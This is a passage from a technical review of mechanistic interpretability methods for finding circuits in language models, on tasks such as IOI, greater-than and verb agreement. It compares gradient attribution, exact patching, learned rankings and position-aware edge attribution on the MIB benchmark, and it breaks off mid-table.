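*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* traces verb agreement in Pythia-1b, a 16-layer model, using pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". Only the subject differs within each pair, which changes the correct verb from "is" to "are". The final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head.

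Ten of the neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12. They respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular ones. They seem to amplify a distinction the model has already made, probably in the MLP block of layer 0. Replacing that block's output at the subject with an average made the model much worse at predicting the verb, while doing the same in layer 5 had almost no effect. Head 7 in layer 13 (L13 H7) then carries the subject's number to the last position. There, in layers 14 and 15, three neurons promote the correct verb form and five oppose it.

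Replacing the circuit's activations with averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing them with activations from the other sentence moved the preference 83% of the way to that sentence's value. When the researchers did the same to the head and every neuron in the relevant layers at the two positions, which is about 6,000 times as many neurons, the results were 83% and 88%. But they chose some of the circuit's 18 neurons by hand, and they don't claim that it is complete.

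The two-position account of agreement leaves out a third position, the preposition. L13 H7 also reads the subject's number from there, so some of that information must have moved to the preposition earlier. When the researchers patched only what the head reads from one position, the score was 0.380 for the subject, 0.184 for the preposition and 0.016 for the noun after the preposition. Agreement therefore isn't strictly a two-position task, but a circuit confined to two positions accounts for most of the behaviour. In IOI, a circuit without the two heads at the third position would lose more than half of the behaviour.

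The preposition became important only as training progressed. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the model relied mainly on two heads in layer 15 that read almost entirely from the subject. The model's accuracy was 99.0% at that point and 94.8% at the end of training. Over the same period, the number of subject neurons needed for half the effect fell from an estimated 555 to 31. The circuit came to use fewer neurons while drawing on more positions, which shows that spread and number of components are distinct. A researcher could use these checkpoints to vary the spread without changing the task, although the falling number of neurons would complicate the comparison.

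A rule that reads only the last position could find L13 H7 and the eight neurons after it, but none of the ten at the subject. The components it finds may also depend on the last word. When the researchers added an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", swapping the circuit's activations moved the preference only 42% of the way. They suspect the late neurons work only directly after a noun phrase.

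In the shortest prompt, "The guard", by contrast, the changed token is also the last, which makes the task as close to strictly single-position as any in these studies. The circuit found on the longer sentences still worked there, though slightly less well. Averaging its activations removed 67% of the preference, and exchanging them moved it by 78%.

The study also provides some indirect evidence about the magnitude heuristic. The researchers measured how much each neuron's activation differed between the singular and plural forms of 447 nouns. Six of the ten subject neurons had the largest difference in their layer, and the other four ranked highly. Picking the top neuron in each of layers 1 to 12 would therefore give six neurons from the circuit and six others, without using a gradient. This result probably makes the heuristic look better than it is, because the researchers had found some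 of their candidates by a method that itself uses activation differences, and because ranking within each layer is easier than ranking across the whole model.

Magnitude is a worse guide at the last position, where some neurons promote the correct verb and others oppose it. If we rank the eight late neurons by the difference between their average activations for singular and plural subjects, the top two (2.9 and 1.7) promote the correct verb. The next three (1.6, 1.4 and 1.3) oppose it, and the only other helpful neuron comes sixth (1.1). Keeping the top five by magnitude would therefore include three that oppose the correct verb. Signed gradient scores should separate the two kinds. This problem arises within a single position, so it's evidence against the idea that gradients help only when the signal is spread out.

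### Dates

In the greater-than task, a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits that make a later year. The two prompts in a contrastive pair can differ only in the last two digits of the start year. The final "17" is then the same token in both prompts, so any difference at that position must come from attention heads that read the start year, either directly or through positions in between. The circuit must therefore use at least two positions, even though only one token changed.

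Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, studied this task in three models of similar size. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, and OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. All three gave a valid later year 99.6% of the time. Xu ranked the heads in each model by how strongly they attend from the last position to the start year's final digits, then disabled the top five by replacing their outputs with averages.

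In Pythia, disabling the heads lowered accuracy by 69 percentage points, whereas disabling five random heads in the same layers had no effect. This would be expected if a few heads carry the start year straight to the end. In OLMo, accuracy fell by less than 1 point, but the gap between the scores for later and earlier years narrowed by 1.98, from about 5.0. The heads evidently contribute, but OLMo can choose a valid year without them.

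The results in OLMoE are less clear. Disabling the top five heads reduced performance by 4.6 points, while disabling a group of eight previous-token heads reduced it by 6.0. Those heads move information from each token to the next, so OLMoE may also use positions between the two years. In Pythia, greater-than seems less spread out than IOI, but this may not hold for every model.

### How the corrupted prompt changes the picture

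If a component's activation at some position is the same in both prompts, gradient attribution and the magnitude heuristic both give it a score of zero there. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore limits where any search can find a signal. For the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the options include:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Signal can start at | What changes | What stays the same |
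|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Second "John" | The answer, which name is repeated and where it first stood | The whole first clause |
| John and Mary … John | "Mary" | Where the repeated name first stood | The answer and which name is repeated |
| Anna and Paul … Paul | "Mary" | The names, including the answer | The pattern of repetition |
| Anna and Paul … Lucy | "Mary" | The names, and no name is repeated | The rest of the sentence |

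Replacing only the second "John" with "Mary" gives the previous-token heads at "went" a contrastive signal of exactly zero, even though disabling them removes more than half of the circuit's logit difference. Neither a better scoring rule nor exact patching can recover them. The zero signal also explains why Nanda's patching sweep, which used a pair of this kind, found only two active positions. With these prompts, IOI looks about as concentrated as verb agreement.

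Swapping the two names in the first clause causes a different problem. The usual patching score divides by the gap between the two prompts' logit differences, which should be close to zero because the answer is "Mary" in both. Yet the swap changes a lot inside the model. When Wang and colleagues ran the original prompt with the S-inhibition heads' outputs taken from the swapped one, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" now had a higher logit than "Mary".

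They used this approach to separate two kinds of information that the S-inhibition heads send: which name is repeated, and where it first stood. When the outputs came from a prompt with new names in the same pattern (the "Anna and Paul … Paul" type), the logit difference fell only to 2.45. With new names and the swapped order together, it fell to −1.96. All their results fit a simple sum reasonably well:

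$$LD \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}}$$

Each *s* is 1 if the information matches the original prompt and −1 if it points to the other name or location. For an unrelated name, $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0. The location counts for more than twice as much as the name.

A contrastive pair that changes the names but keeps the pattern doesn't change the location, so it hides most of what these heads contribute. It would hide the duplicate-token and induction heads almost completely. Patching the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from prompts with different names in the same places had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. When the prompts changed the location, patching those outputs had at least 88% of that effect.

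Zhang and Nanda show that the choice of corruption affects which heads a search finds. They counted a head as detected if its patching effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they replaced only the second mention of the subject with the other name and measured the logit difference, they detected both negative name movers, three of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the two induction heads, but only one of the three name movers and neither of the two duplicate-token heads. When they instead changed both names in the first clause to random ones, almost every variant of the method found all three name movers.

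Their explanation is that replacing the second subject with the other name shows where the model determines which name is the answer, while putting new names in the first clause shows where it processes the names themselves. They recommend corrupting different tokens in turn. A fair comparison of selection rules therefore has to use the same prompts for both.

Zhang and Nanda also compared replacing a name with adding random noise to its embedding, a common method in earlier work. Noise can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the task. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the correct name 58% of their attention on average. With a replaced name, they worked normally and attended to the new answer, but with noise they split their attention between the two names (26% and 21%). Noise also made one of the duplicate-token heads appear to hurt performance when it helps. Such an error would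 distort any ranking that uses the sign of a component's effect.

The choice of corruption and metric can change whether an effect looks concentrated at one position or spread over several. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and patched the MLP outputs at every token, five layers at a time. They then divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens. Measured by logit difference, the ratio was 1.22 when they replaced the subject and 0.77 when they added noise, so the effect was larger at the last token in the first case and at the middle tokens in the second. Measured by the probability of the correct answer, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.74, so the effect was larger at the last token in both cases.

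### Choosing heads by attention pattern

Researchers who know the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small can take a shortcut in other models by looking for heads with the same attention patterns. Xu tried this with 500 IOI prompts. To find name movers, for example, Xu looked for heads that attend from the last position to the correct name more than to the subject. The figures below are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after disabling each group of heads, with averages for ten random sets of heads in the same layers in brackets. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct name was the top prediction.

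| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Top five name-mover | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| Top five S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

The group that does the most damage when disabled is different in each model. Pythia's candidate name movers have the expected attention pattern, but disabling them slightly improves accuracy. In OLMo, disabling the name movers lowers accuracy, but the results for random sets vary so much that the difference isn't convincing. The name movers are clearly the most important group for accuracy only in OLMoE.

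Some of these heads matter more than they appear to in the table. Disabling the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE barely changed its accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so the model still chose the right name, but by a much smaller margin. In Pythia, disabling the name movers and S-inhibition heads together lowered accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition heads alone. The name movers may therefore be a partial backup, and Xu's description of them as mere correlates of the task seems too strong.

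Pythia's previous-token heads are the most interesting case for a last-position rule because much of their computation happens at earlier positions, while Xu's tests for name movers and S-inhibition heads measure only attention from the last position. Xu doesn't report the ten random sets for the previous-token heads, but disabling these heads probably doesn't simply damage the model, because it had no effect on Pythia's accuracy at greater-than.

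Xu's figures for GPT-2 small are harder to reconcile with other work. Xu reports that the model scores the correct name above the subject on only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Differences in prompts and scoring may explain some of this, but the 42-point gap between Xu and Wang and colleagues, on what should be the same measure, needs an explanation. The gap matters less for the three larger models, all of which preferred the correct name on more than 99% of prompts.

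Comparing tasks within Pythia gives the hypothesis some apparent support. Choosing heads by attention worked very well on greater-than, where one token supplies the relevant information. It failed badly on a task with more names to track, in which the model reads where two people live and must then complete a sentence about one of them. Disabling the five heads that seemed most relevant on that task raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of the prompt, whatever it is, and only secondarily to the relevant city.

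OLMo shows the opposite pattern. Disabling the heads chosen by attention had almost no effect on accuracy at greater-than, but disabling the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy on IOI by 32 points. If spread were the main reason simple rules fail, greater-than should have been the easier task for these rules in both models. Part of the difference may come from measuring accuracy, since disabling the attention-selected heads did narrow OLMo's margin on greater-than.

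None of this tests the magnitude heuristic directly, because Xu measured where heads attend on one prompt at a time, not how much their outputs change between two prompts. A head can change its output a lot without an unusual attention pattern. Ranking the same heads by activation difference might or might not have avoided Pythia's unhelpful name movers. Xu didn't rank the heads by gradient either, so we don't know whether gradient attribution would have found the previous-token heads that Pythia depends on.

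## Experiments that compare selection rules on the same task

A direct test of the hypothesis would rank the same components by gradient attribution and by a magnitude heuristic, once on IOI and once on a task whose signal stays at one position. If the hypothesis is right, gradient attribution should outperform the magnitude heuristic on IOI and perform about equally well on the other task. No known study reports or tests for this result.

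Most published comparisons test gradient methods against each other, exact patching, or rankings learned through training. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, compares attribution patching with three other methods on both IOI and greater-than, but none of the four ranks components by the size of their activation difference. Researchers have also tried a few rules without gradients, though none of these is a plain magnitude heuristic either. We can therefore use the existing results to judge whether a good gradient ranking matters more on IOI than elsewhere, but not how much of its advantage a magnitude heuristic would share.

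### How MIB scores a ranking

The most useful numbers come from MIB, the benchmark on which Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and learned masks were best at finding circuits. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tuned and reran many of these methods on MIB's 12 combinations of task and model. Each component, whether an attention head, a whole MLP block or the input, has one score for all token positions.

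The benchmark's main score is CPR (circuit performance ratio), the area under the faithfulness curve across the ten circuit sizes:

$$\text{CPR} = \sum_{i} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_{i+1} - p_i)\,\bigl(f(p_i) + f(p_{i+1})\bigr)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of components in the circuit and *f* is its faithfulness. A ranking whose circuits match the full model at every size scores about 1. A random ranking scores about 0.25, because its circuits recover almost nothing until they contain more than half of the components. The area under the curve is then only the triangle between 50% and 100%.

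Because faithfulness can exceed 1, CPR has no upper limit, and a ranking scores higher if it puts components that oppose the correct answer last. A signed gradient score can produce such a ranking, but a magnitude heuristic can't, even if the whole circuit acts at one position, because it has no sign. If someone ran the direct test with CPR, part of any gap between the two methods would therefore come from the missing sign rather than from how the circuit is spread across positions.

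A very high CPR means that the selected components exaggerate the behaviour they are supposed to reproduce. With a score of 2, they move the logit difference twice as far from the fully ablated model's value as the complete model does, averaged over circuit sizes.

Large circuits also dominate the score, because 90% of the range of circuit sizes lies above 10%. Arora and colleagues therefore added a second measure, compactness. It replaces faithfulness with the share of prompts on which the circuit still ranks the correct answer higher. It also averages over circuit size on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% of the components counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%.

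### Gradient methods on IOI and other tasks

The table gives CPR on MIB's validation set for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions. "Integrated gradients" averages the gradient over blends of the two prompts, as EAP-IG does for connections.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama | Addition, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | ARC-Easy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
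| Random order (approximate) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plain gradient attribution | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 1.29 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.22 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| Exact patching, restoring | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Exact patching, breaking | 1.55 | 0.42 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
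| Learned ranking | 1.83 | 2.22 | 1.67 | 2.69 | 2.20 |

On IOI, plain gradient attribution did no better than chance in GPT-2 small, and it also scored 0.25 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma 2 2B. According to the hypothesis, gradients should help most on this task.

The failure probably comes from a few MLP blocks. A score of 0.25 implies that the circuits recovered almost nothing at any size up to half of the components, so the ranking must have placed at least one essential component in its bottom half. Arora and colleagues found that the weak gradient methods differed from their learned ranking on MLP blocks but not on attention heads. That fits Nanda's finding that the gradient estimate is bad for GPT-2 small's first MLP block. If the estimate mistakenly gives an essential block a large negative score, the block falls to the bottom of the ranking and every circuit without it fails.

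The AtP results support the same conclusion. AtP uses the same basic formula but scored 0.77 on IOI in GPT-2 small, and AtP\* scored 0.80. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute values of scores, which would rank a block near the top if its score were wrongly large and negative. Taking absolute values would also include components that really do oppose the answer, which may be why neither method scored above 0.95 on any task.

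A magnitude heuristic might well have beaten plain gradient attribution here, because the first MLP block should change a lot when a name changes, and a ranking by size would probably include it early. The hypothesis is plausible only if "gradient attribution" means a version that gives reasonable estimates for the components being ranked. The plain version evidently doesn't do that for whole MLP blocks, though it may be good enough for attention heads.

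Averaging the gradient fixes most of this. Five steps were enough for IOI in GPT-2 small but not in Llama, where ten steps raised the score from 0.39 to 1.52 and thirty raised it no further. Expected gradients, which uses one random blend per pair of prompts, scored 1.80 on IOI in Llama and averaged 1.31 over all 12 combinations, against 1.30 for the ten-step method. It needs only one backward pass per pair, so a good gradient ranking takes fairly little compute.

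### Is the gap wider on IOI?

If we take the ten-step method as a good gradient ranking and 0.25 as chance, IOI has the widest margin over chance in Llama and Qwen. In Llama the margin is 1.27 on IOI, 0.98 on subtraction, 0.97 on addition, 0.83 on the easy version of ARC, 0.82 on the hard version, and 0.70 on multiple choice. In Qwen it is 1.12 on IOI and 0.77 on multiple choice. In Gemma the margins on IOI (1.34), multiple choice (1.26) and ARC-Easy (1.25) are close.

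The gap is wider on IOI in all three models that allow the comparison. I wouldn't put much weight on this, for two reasons related to the score.

 The highest score that a ranking can reach differs between tasks, and random order is a much weaker opponent than a magnitude heuristic.

The learned ranking gives a rough idea of how much room for improvement each task leaves. On IOI in Llama, ten-step integrated gradients achieves 64% of the learned ranking's margin over chance. It does somewhat better on addition (68%) and subtraction (76%), and achieves between 29% and 43% on the other three tasks. A magnitude heuristic could perform anywhere from no better than random order to better than the integrated-gradients ranking, and this could vary by task.

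Exact patching is a stronger baseline, and the Llama results against it closely resemble the predicted pattern. Ten-step integrated gradients beat exact patching in the breaking direction by 1.10 on IOI. The two methods were within 0.03 of each other on addition and subtraction, and exact patching was ahead by 0.06 to 0.29 on the remaining three tasks.

But spread across positions is a poor explanation for that pattern. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small spans three positions, yet the gradient ranking had no advantage there (the scores were 1.54 and 1.55). The gap on IOI instead grows with model size, from 0.24 in Qwen to 0.83 in Gemma and 1.10 in Llama. Backup components seem a likelier cause, since breaking one component has little effect if another takes over.

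The direction of patching mattered more than the choice between exact patching and gradients. Restoring one clean activation at a time averaged 0.28 over the 12 combinations, about the same as random order, while breaking one at a time averaged 1.15. Restoring one component rarely has any effect when the rest of the run is corrupted, so most of the restoration scores are uninformative. Each kind of exact patching took 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes per task.

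### What a learned ranking adds

Arora and colleagues' own method, Matryoshka attribution, learns its scores by training. At each step the program draws a circuit size *k* at random and gives every component a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_H = \sigma(s_H + c_k), \qquad \sum_H \alpha_H = k$$

The score of component *H* is $s_H$, σ is an S-shaped function, and $c_k$ is the shift that makes the weights add up to *k*. For example, with scores of 2, 0, 0 and −2 and *k* = 2, the shift is zero and the weights are 0.88, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.12. Each weight sets how much of the component's output comes from its own computation, and the rest comes from its value on the corrupted prompt. The program measures the logit difference and adjusts the scores to increase it. Because *k* changes at every step, a single ranking has to work for both small and large circuits.

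Arora and colleagues prove that the method's first update is, on average, a form of integrated gradients that gives more weight to the middle of the path between the prompts. Without learning, the method averaged 1.33 over the 12 combinations, about the same as ordinary integrated gradients, and with learning it averaged 2.06. The difference comes from updating each score while other components are partly missing, so the ranking reflects how components work together.

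The improvement is almost entirely in the larger circuits. On compactness, the learned ranking averaged 0.48 and ten-step integrated gradients averaged 0.47. Two older methods for learning masks did worse, at 0.31 and 0.36, although both beat integrated gradients on CPR. The best method therefore depends on the circuit size a researcher needs, and one who wants a circuit of a few dozen components may gain very little from learning the ranking.

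### Verb agreement and arithmetic

Arora and colleagues also tested Llama on four kinds of verb agreement and four kinds of arithmetic. The agreement tasks come closest to varying the spread while keeping the task the same. In simple sentences, and in agreement inside a relative clause ("the guard that the doctors …"), the verb normally comes straight after its subject. In the other two, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separates them, so attention has to carry the subject's number to a later position. These are the CPR scores on the test set, again for heads and whole MLP blocks:

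| Task | Random order | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, simple | 0.21 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| Agreement, inside a relative clause | 0.23 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| Agreement, across a prepositional phrase | 0.22 | 1.21 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| Agreement, across a relative clause | 0.21 | 1.26 | 1.27 | 1.65 |
| Addition | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1.20 | 1.89 |
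| Months | 0.18 | 0.14 | 1.08 | 1.38 |
| Weekdays | 0.18 | 0.14 | 1.15 | 1.56 |
| Hours | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 1.26 |

Integrated gradients beats random order by 0.89 and 0.90 when the subject is next to the verb, and by 1.03 and 1.06 when other words come between them. The learned ranking's margin grows more, from 0.91 and 0.96 to 1.29 and 1.44. These increases are consistent with selection mattering more in circuits with higher spread.

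This support is weak, though, because the differences for integrated gradients are small and come from one model. Longer sentences may also contain more components that oppose the right verb, which would raise CPR for any ranking that uses signed scores. When the researchers ranked individual neurons at individual positions, the margin was again smallest for simple sentences (1.36). But the margin for agreement inside a relative clause (1.56) was closer to those for the two tasks with intervening words (1.68 and 1.62) than to the one for simple sentences.

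On the simple sentences, a gradient ranking scored 1.10 and a random ranking 0.21, even with the subject as the last token. If gradients add nothing when the spread is low, a magnitude heuristic should also score about 1.10 on this task. Ranking the same components by activation difference would settle this without computing any gradients.

Plain gradient attribution had the opposite result on arithmetic, scoring below random order on all four tasks. MLP blocks are probably the cause again. When Arora and colleagues ranked individual neurons at each position instead of whole blocks, plain gradient attribution had a slightly higher CPR than integrated gradients on addition (1.00 against 0.99), months (1.13 against 1.06) and hours (1.11 against 1.06).

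In small circuits of neurons, however, the plain gradient still did worse than integrated gradients. On arithmetic, its compactness was 0.27 to 0.38, compared with 0.49 to 0.55 for integrated gradients. The gap was much smaller on agreement, where the plain gradient scored 0.59 to 0.63 and integrated gradients 0.66 to 0.69. An arithmetic prompt requires the model to combine two inputs, usually from different positions, whereas agreement depends on one noun. The plain gradient may therefore be less accurate in the very circuits where it should help under the hypothesis. This is a guess, because nobody measured the spread of these tasks, and arithmetic differs from agreement in many other ways.

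Plain gradient scores were also unstable between the two sets of experiments. They rose from 0.25 on MIB's validation set to 0.65 in the later tests for IOI in Qwen, and from 0.57 to 1.18 for ARC-Easy in Llama. The later tests used more prompts, so sampling noise may account for some of the change. Integrated gradients scores changed much less on the same two tasks, from 1.37 to 1.46 and from 1.08 to 1.12.

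### Rules that do without a gradient

*Circuit Fingerprints* reports circuits comparable to those of gradient methods on IOI, verb agreement and multiple choice, in four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Its selection rule uses only the final token. This seems at first to be strong evidence against the hypothesis, since the rule does well on IOI despite ignoring most positions.

The rule starts by passing the two possible answers, "Mary" and "John" say, through the model on their own. The difference between their final-layer vectors, $\Delta r$, is the answer direction. The rule then scores each component by how far its change between the clean and corrupted prompts points that way:

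$$S_c = \left\langle \Delta o_c,\; \frac{W_c^{\top} \Delta r}{\lVert \Delta r \rVert} \right\rangle$$

Here $\Delta o_c$ is the change in the component's output before the matrix $W_c$ writes it to the residual stream. If $\Delta r$ pointed exactly along *u*, the direction that separates the two answers' logits, this would rank components in the same order as direct logit attribution, and therefore in the same order as the gradient for late components. It isn't obvious that $\Delta r$ points along *u*, because the model's final vector for "Mary" on its own predicts the word after "Mary". The overlap with a gradient method in layers 9 to 11 suggests that the two directions are close enough for IOI.

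A second stage assigns importance to components that act through others. It works backwards from the last layer and passes part of each component's importance to the earlier components that supply its input. For an attention head, the procedure first divides the importance among the query, key and value channels. It tries all eight combinations of clean and corrupted channels and averages what each channel adds.

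Suppose a head's key makes no difference, and the head scores 6 when only its query is clean, 9 when its query and value are both clean, and 0 whenever its query is corrupted. The query then gets 7.5 of the 9 points and the value gets 1.5. The name movers depend mainly on their queries, as one would expect if the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. The S-inhibition heads depend mainly on their keys.

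Like a backward pass, this procedure estimates how sensitive the answer is to each component and traces that sensitivity through the layers, but it uses inner products instead of derivatives. Its success suggests that direction matters and that a researcher can account for direction without computing a gradient. A heuristic based only on the size of the activation difference would discard the inner product in the formula above, so the result doesn't suggest that size is enough.

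The procedure in *Circuit Fingerprints* ignores indirect effects from before the final token, so it cannot measure what the nine early IOI heads, such as the duplicate-token heads, contribute at earlier positions. The paper acknowledges this simplification.

The faithfulness test may hide part of this weakness. MIB scores whole components, so a circuit that includes an MLP block keeps that block's output at every position, regardless of which position led to its selection. If an MLP block matters at both the subject and the last token, a final-token rule can select it for its effect at the last token, and the circuit then also keeps its effect at the subject. This can't happen with a duplicate-token head, which has no second role at the last token. A test that selected components separately at each position would be harder for a final-token rule and more relevant to the hypothesis.

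The paper also gives an example of a signal at one position that probably makes little difference to the answer. In "After Mary and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a bottle to", the late heads show a similar pattern at "gave" and at the final "to", perhaps because "Mary" could also follow "gave". A magnitude heuristic that summed over every position would count the signal at both. This should do little harm when selecting whole heads, since mostly the same heads matter at "to", but it would waste places in a circuit that listed each head and position separately.

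*Information Flow Routes* (2024) traces back from the prediction and keeps the connections whose contribution exceeds a threshold. On IOI, the routes consisted mostly of heads that Wang and colleagues had already found, but also included several that were active on nearly every prompt. Subtracting the results for contrasting prompts removed these general-purpose heads.

The magnitude heuristic also relies on subtraction. Comparing two prompts removes much of the irrelevant activity even without gradients, so some of the precision one might credit to the gradient could come from the contrast. Subtraction can also hide important components. The IOI circuit depends on the previous-token heads, but they didn't stand out in the difference because they were important for both kinds of prompt.

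### Which IOI heads a ranking finds

Gradient attribution combines sensitivity with an activation difference. *Beyond Patching* separates the two with SCA, a method that uses gradients but no contrastive pairs, so it includes the sensitivity but not the activation difference. The researchers ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and compared the order with the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. They summarized each ranking by its mean average precision, which is 1 if all 26 heads come first.

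SCA scored 0.694, while gradient methods with contrastive pairs scored between 0.86 and 0.89. But SCA was better at the top of the list. It gave the three name movers an average rank of 2.3 (the best possible is 2), while EAP-IG gave them 6.3. The S-inhibition heads averaged 5.8 with SCA and 6.8 with EAP-IG. SCA lost its advantage between roughly the 15th and 50th places, where the contrastive methods found the induction and duplicate-token heads and SCA didn't.

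Rules that use gradients can also miss the early heads, as one did when it used a gradient without contrast. A final-token rule with contrast but no gradient can't trace these heads' effects. The methods that found them combined a gradient with activation differences from earlier positions. A magnitude heuristic that covered every position would also have those differences, and might find the same heads if the corrupted prompt changed their outputs. Comparing this heuristic with the gradient methods would be the most informative addition to the IOI literature, because it would separate the value of the gradient from the value of the extra positions.

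A ranking could score lower against the list of 26 heads for reasons that hardly affect faithfulness, because the list includes arbitrarily chosen backup heads and leaves out the MLP blocks. The list also applies only to GPT-2 small. Xu places OLMo's IOI circuit in heads in layers 8, 10, 11 and 13 that attend from the last position to the subject, so a rule confined to the last position might lose less in OLMo than in GPT-2 small.

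Gradients can narrow the search for influential attention heads on IOI in a larger model. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) ranks combinations of an attention head and a pair of names in EuroLLM 1.7B, which answers 99.9% of the IOI prompts correctly. The paper then raises each attention weight to 0.99 and measures the effect on the logit difference, which is initially 5.26. The top 3% of the gradient ranking contains every combination that raises the difference by more than 0.60. Testing only that 3% would have saved almost 97% of the computation, but the experiment doesn't establish whether a simpler ranking would have found the same combinations.

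### The gaps by task

The gaps below are differences in CPR unless the table gives another measure, and a positive gap means the first rule did better. "Integrated gradients" means the ten-step version. Except in the two IOI comparisons in GPT-2 small, the spread is a judgement based on what the task requires or on circuits in other models.

| Task | Likely spread | Rules compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
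| IOI, four models | High in GPT-2 small | Integrated gradients and random order | 1.12 to 1.34 |
| Addition and subtraction, Llama | Probably high | Integrated gradients and random order | 0.97 and 0.98 |
| Multiple choice, three models | Unknown | Integrated gradients and random order | 0.70 to 1.26 |
| ARC, Gemma and Llama | Unknown | Integrated gradients and random order | 0.82 to 1.25 |
| Agreement, subject next to verb, Llama | Low | Integrated gradients and random order | 0.89 and 0.90 |
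| Agreement, words in between, Llama | Moderate | Integrated gradients and random order | 1.03 and 1.06 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | High | Integrated gradients and exact patching (breaking) | −0.01 |
| IOI, Llama | Probably high | Integrated gradients and exact patching (breaking) | 1.10 |
| Agreement, four tasks, Llama | Low to moderate | Integrated gradients and plain gradient | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Arithmetic, four tasks, Llama | Probably high | Integrated gradients and plain gradient | 0.77 to 1.06 |
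| IOI heads, GPT-2 small | High | Gradients with and without contrastive pairs | 0.17 to 0.20 (mean average precision) |
| Any task | Any | Gradient attribution and a magnitude heuristic | No known comparison |

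## Measuring how far a circuit is spread over token positions

Most of the labels for spread in the comparisons so far ("high", "probably high", "low") are judgements. To test the hypothesis properly, a researcher would have to measure the spread of each task's circuit, which requires a score for every component at every token position and a rule for combining those scores into one number.

### Scoring a connection at each position

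Haklay and colleagues developed position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) to score the connections between components position by position. If both ends of a connection are at the same position, PEAP uses the ordinary formula for gradient attribution, which multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. Position-blind methods add up this score over all positions and keep or drop the connection everywhere, whereas PEAP decides separately at each position.

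The formula doesn't cover attention, which moves information between positions inside a single head. PEAP therefore adds what Haklay and colleagues call crossing edges, which link a head at one position to the same head at a later position. Three of these connections run from each earlier position *t′* to a later position *t*, one each for the head's value, key and query. To score one of them, the program does the following:

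1. Take the head's queries, keys and values from the original prompt.
2. Swap in one vector from the other prompt, such as the key at *t′*. (For a query, the swap affects only the comparison between *t* and *t′*.)
3. Recompute the attention weights and the head's output at *t*.
4. Multiply the change in that output by its gradient.

The third step recomputes the softmax, as AtP\* does, so saturation in the head itself doesn't distort the score, though saturation in later heads still can.

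Treating each token position separately makes the search much larger. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections if one ignores positions. A greater-than prompt has 12 tokens, so copying every connection at each position gives about 390,000, and adding the connections between positions brings the total to about 424,000.

PEAP then builds a circuit backwards from the output at the last position. At each step it adds the connection with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the circuit so far. At the end it removes anything with no path back to the input.

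### Prompts of different lengths

Scores can be averaged over many prompts only if each position has the same role in all of them. Greater-than prompts all come from one template, so the eighth token is always the last two digits of the start year. Most datasets are less regular. One sentence may be about "the war" and the next about "the Black Plague", which is longer and so shifts every later token.

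Haklay and colleagues deal with this by writing a schema, a list of spans that occur in the same order in every prompt. Their schema for IOI divides the usual sentence into nine spans: "When", "Mary", "and", "John", "went", "to the store,", "John", "gave a drink" and "to". To score a connection between two spans, they add up the scores for all the matching connections between their tokens and average the sum over the prompts. To test a circuit on a prompt, the program converts each span back into that prompt's tokens.

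A schema works for only one order. IOI prompts that begin "When John and Mary" need a separate schema because the two names have swapped places.

Writing schemas by hand takes time and some knowledge of the task, so Haklay and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them from 15 example prompts. In one version, the researchers gave Claude only the text. In another, they added a mask marking the tokens to which the model under study was most sensitive, measured by multiplying each token's embedding by its gradient. In the best of three attempts for each task, Claude validly divided 92% to 100% of the prompts.

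### What the separation of positions gained

Haklay and colleagues compared position-aware and position-blind circuits on three tasks: IOI, greater-than, and Winobias, a set of sentences about pronouns and professions. They used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. Their main measure was how often the circuit's top prediction matched the full model's.

| Task and model | Possible connections | Result for position-aware circuits |
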